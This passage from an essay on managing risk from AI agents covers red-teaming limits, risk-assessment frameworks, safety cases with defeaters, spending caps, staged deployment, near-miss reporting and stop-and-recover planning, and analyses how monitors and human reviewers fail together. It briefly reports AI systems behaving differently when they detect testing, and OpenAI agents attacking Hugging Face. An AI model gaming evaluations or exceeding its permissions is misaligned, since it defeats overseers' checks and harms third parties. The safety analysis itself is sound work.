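which is better than 50% but hardly reassuring. The company doesn't actually know the 60% figure, either. It could estimate it by planting 20 weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, but the planted ones would be of kinds that the company had already thought of. AI systems have also sometimes behaved differently when they could tell that somebody was testing them, which makes a clean result weaker still.

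If the team finds a weakness, that is much stronger evidence than finding none, because one genuine failure shows that a failure mode exists. Fixing the weakness makes the system safer but doesn't show how many others remain.

### Risk assessment adapted to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that starts from what an AI system is and what it can do. They argue that starting from a list of components, as reactor analysts could, doesn't work for a neural network because nobody can divide it into parts with their own failure rates. They also note that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

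Assessors go through a taxonomy with four main headings: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each item could lead to harm, whether the system performs well or badly. Then they trace the causal chain forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the system. For the company's agent, the list would include "can schedule programs". Someone tracing that item forwards has a good chance of noticing the midnight job, which an analyst starting from the three safeguards had missed.

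To avoid false precision, Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. But the bands widen quickly when analysts combine them. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, its probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A company that could accept a risk of one in 100,000 but not one in 10,000 couldn't tell from that range whether the risk was acceptable.

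Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of them. They also discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams in which every event has a probability for each combination of the events that influence it. For the agent's safeguards, this takes one probability for the test, two for the monitor (depending on whether the test failed) and four for the reviewer. These are the seven numbers required for a full joint distribution. The network shows which numbers are missing, but experts struggle to supply good ones.

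There is no agreement on which of these methods developers should use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what qualifies.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers five stages of managing risk: planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing it. It sorts the gaps by whether scientists disagree on what works, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or companies don't properly do what everybody agrees on. Most AI standards were written for systems with a narrow purpose. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because what a general-purpose system can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the products that others build with it. Most organisations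 don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few open problems on their list may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe its problems. Similarly, a fault tree branch with few listed failure modes may be poorly understood rather than safe.

### Safety cases and reasons to doubt them

The methods so far produce lists of possible failures, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator examines it.

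For the agent, the main claim might be "harm gets through in fewer than 1% of dangerous cases". It would rest on smaller claims about the test, the monitor and the reviewer, each with its own evidence. Writing out the argument reveals hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

Some engineers make this more rigorous by also recording defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument:

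- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. For example, harm may already have got through in a trial.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the model that marked the monitor's answers has the same blind spots as the monitor.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The monitor may really have missed only 5% of the test cases, but those cases may not resemble the ones in service.

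The company has to answer each defeater or weaken its claim. This protects well against false assumptions if somebody lists the right defeaters. If the company has answered nine of ten listed defeaters, it can't conclude its claim is 90% likely to be true, because the tenth alone might invalidate the claim and there could be others nobody has listed.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Someone who wants the system approved is less likely to think of defeaters, so someone who gains nothing from approval is a better choice for this job.

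The doubt that remains should appear in the final claim. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues worked out how to do this conservatively. Suppose an expert is confident, except for a doubt of x, that a system's failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure is then no more than

x + y − xy

If an engineer is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, the formula gives slightly more than 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. The engineer might think a claim of 1 in 1,000 very cautious, but to support it with this formula he would have to be at least 99.9% sure of his bound, even if that bound were zero.

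A clean record can greatly reduce this worst case. For the company's agent, a 5% doubt about the analysis allowed a risk as high as 5.01%. After 1,000 dangerous cases without harm, the same reasoning gives a worst case of about 0.014%, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. But this works only if the 1,000 cases resemble those the agent meets in service. If the company's 5% doubt is about whether they do, the clean record barely reduces it.

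Mylius reviewed AI developers' published safety frameworks in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. He also cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents named somebody with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with the authority to cut it back.

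OpenAI has since applied some of the logic of a safety case to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that the company had held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The following month, OpenAI urged Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting for the most advanced systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The independent assessments would address the problem with the Nimrod's safety case if the assessors are free to reject the argument.

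### Limiting harm from failures nobody predicted

A company can also prepare for failure without knowing how it will happen. If the agent can make payments, for example, the company can have its bank refuse to let the agent spend more than $1,000 a day. The agent could then misread an invoice, fall for a fraud or exploit a gap in its instructions, and the loss would still be at most $1,000 a day until somebody noticed. The company doesn't have to list these failure modes, but it does have to foresee what is at risk, since a spending cap doesn't protect confidential data.

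Simpler designs can rule out some failures. If the agent has no access to email, no combination of faults can make it send an email, provided that the restriction really holds. However, it also can't do any useful work by email. Delays loosen the coupling between parts of the system. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, people have a month to discover a mistake, whatever caused it.

Engineers also add margins, for instance by designing a beam to carry three times its expected load. A margin protects against unknown causes as long as they push the system in a direction the engineers expected. The company could reasonably give its reviewer half as many decisions as trials suggest a person can handle, since illness, a bad week or a sudden rush could use up the spare capacity. But a lighter workload wouldn't help if the reviewer never received the request.

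In a staged deployment, a company gives a system to a few users first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a hidden fault does harm in one task in 10,000. If the company releases the system to everyone and it performs a million tasks on the first day, it will do harm about 100 times. If it instead performs 1,000 tasks a day for ten days, the expected number is one, and the company has a 63% chance of seeing the fault before expanding. This delays the full release by ten days. Small trials are bad at catching faults that take months to develop or depend on scale. For example, a reviewer may cope with 20 requests a day but not with 400. OpenAI's smaller training runs have the same weakness, since they can't reveal an ability that appears only in the largest run.

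### Learning from near misses

Fatal accidents often follow incidents in which the last safeguard held. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines didn't hear about it. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

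Since 1976, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, controllers and others report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't punish anybody, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system can reveal failure modes that nobody predicted, because people who have just experienced them describe what happened. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens, and a rise could mean either that flying has become more dangerous or that people are more willing to report mistakes.

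The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the group that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended making more use of operating experience. Analysts take an event that has happened at a plant, set the failure probability of whatever failed to one in the plant's fault and event trees, and recalculate the chance of a core melt. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

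By this measure, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 had about a 7% chance of leading to a core melt. That figure would have made the report of it stand out among the roughly 2,000 that the Commission received in a year. In 2002, workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. This was another significant precursor, and analysts later put the added risk of a core melt at about 6 in 1,000. The programme could rank this event only after somebody had found the hole, and its calculations depend on the same trees, which may be missing branches.

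The company could treat every harmful action that only the reviewer stops as a near miss, but counting near misses isn't enough. If the three safeguards fail independently, 10,000 dangerous cases should include about 24 near misses and about one case in which harm gets through. With the awkward 1% of cases described earlier, there are still about 24 near misses, but harm gets through about 74 times, because in the awkward cases the reviewer usually fails along with the test and the monitor. To tell the two situations apart, the company has to investigate what made each near miss hard to catch and whether the reviewer caught it through skill or luck.

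### Stopping and recovering

If a failure happens, the company needs to be able to stop the agent and undo the damage. This requires a stop button that somebody has the authority to press, a way to detect trouble in time, and backups that the agent can't alter. The company should also practise using these safeguards, because nobody knows how likely a backup is to fail if it has never been restored.

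OpenAI's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how disruptive a pause can be. OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then examined the remaining workloads one by one before letting them resume. The company writes that meeting its new standards has involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20%. A company that expects this much disruption will be tempted to wait for more evidence before pausing, and may then pause too late.

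Stopping a system also limits only the damage that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI could pause its models, but that wouldn't undo the break-in at Hugging Face. If the first failure could kill millions of people or leave humanity unable to regain control, there may be nobody able to restore the backups or learn from the incident report. Near-miss reporting can still help if milder incidents come first and people recognise them, as can staged deployment if the early stages are survivable. Neither condition is guaranteed for a system with abilities that no earlier system had.

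A restriction in place from the beginning doesn't require the company to survive a first failure. If a leak could never be reversed, the company can keep the data where the agent can't reach it and accept that some work will take longer. If a model might be dangerous no matter how few permissions it has, the equivalent decision is whether to build it at all, which the developer can make before training.
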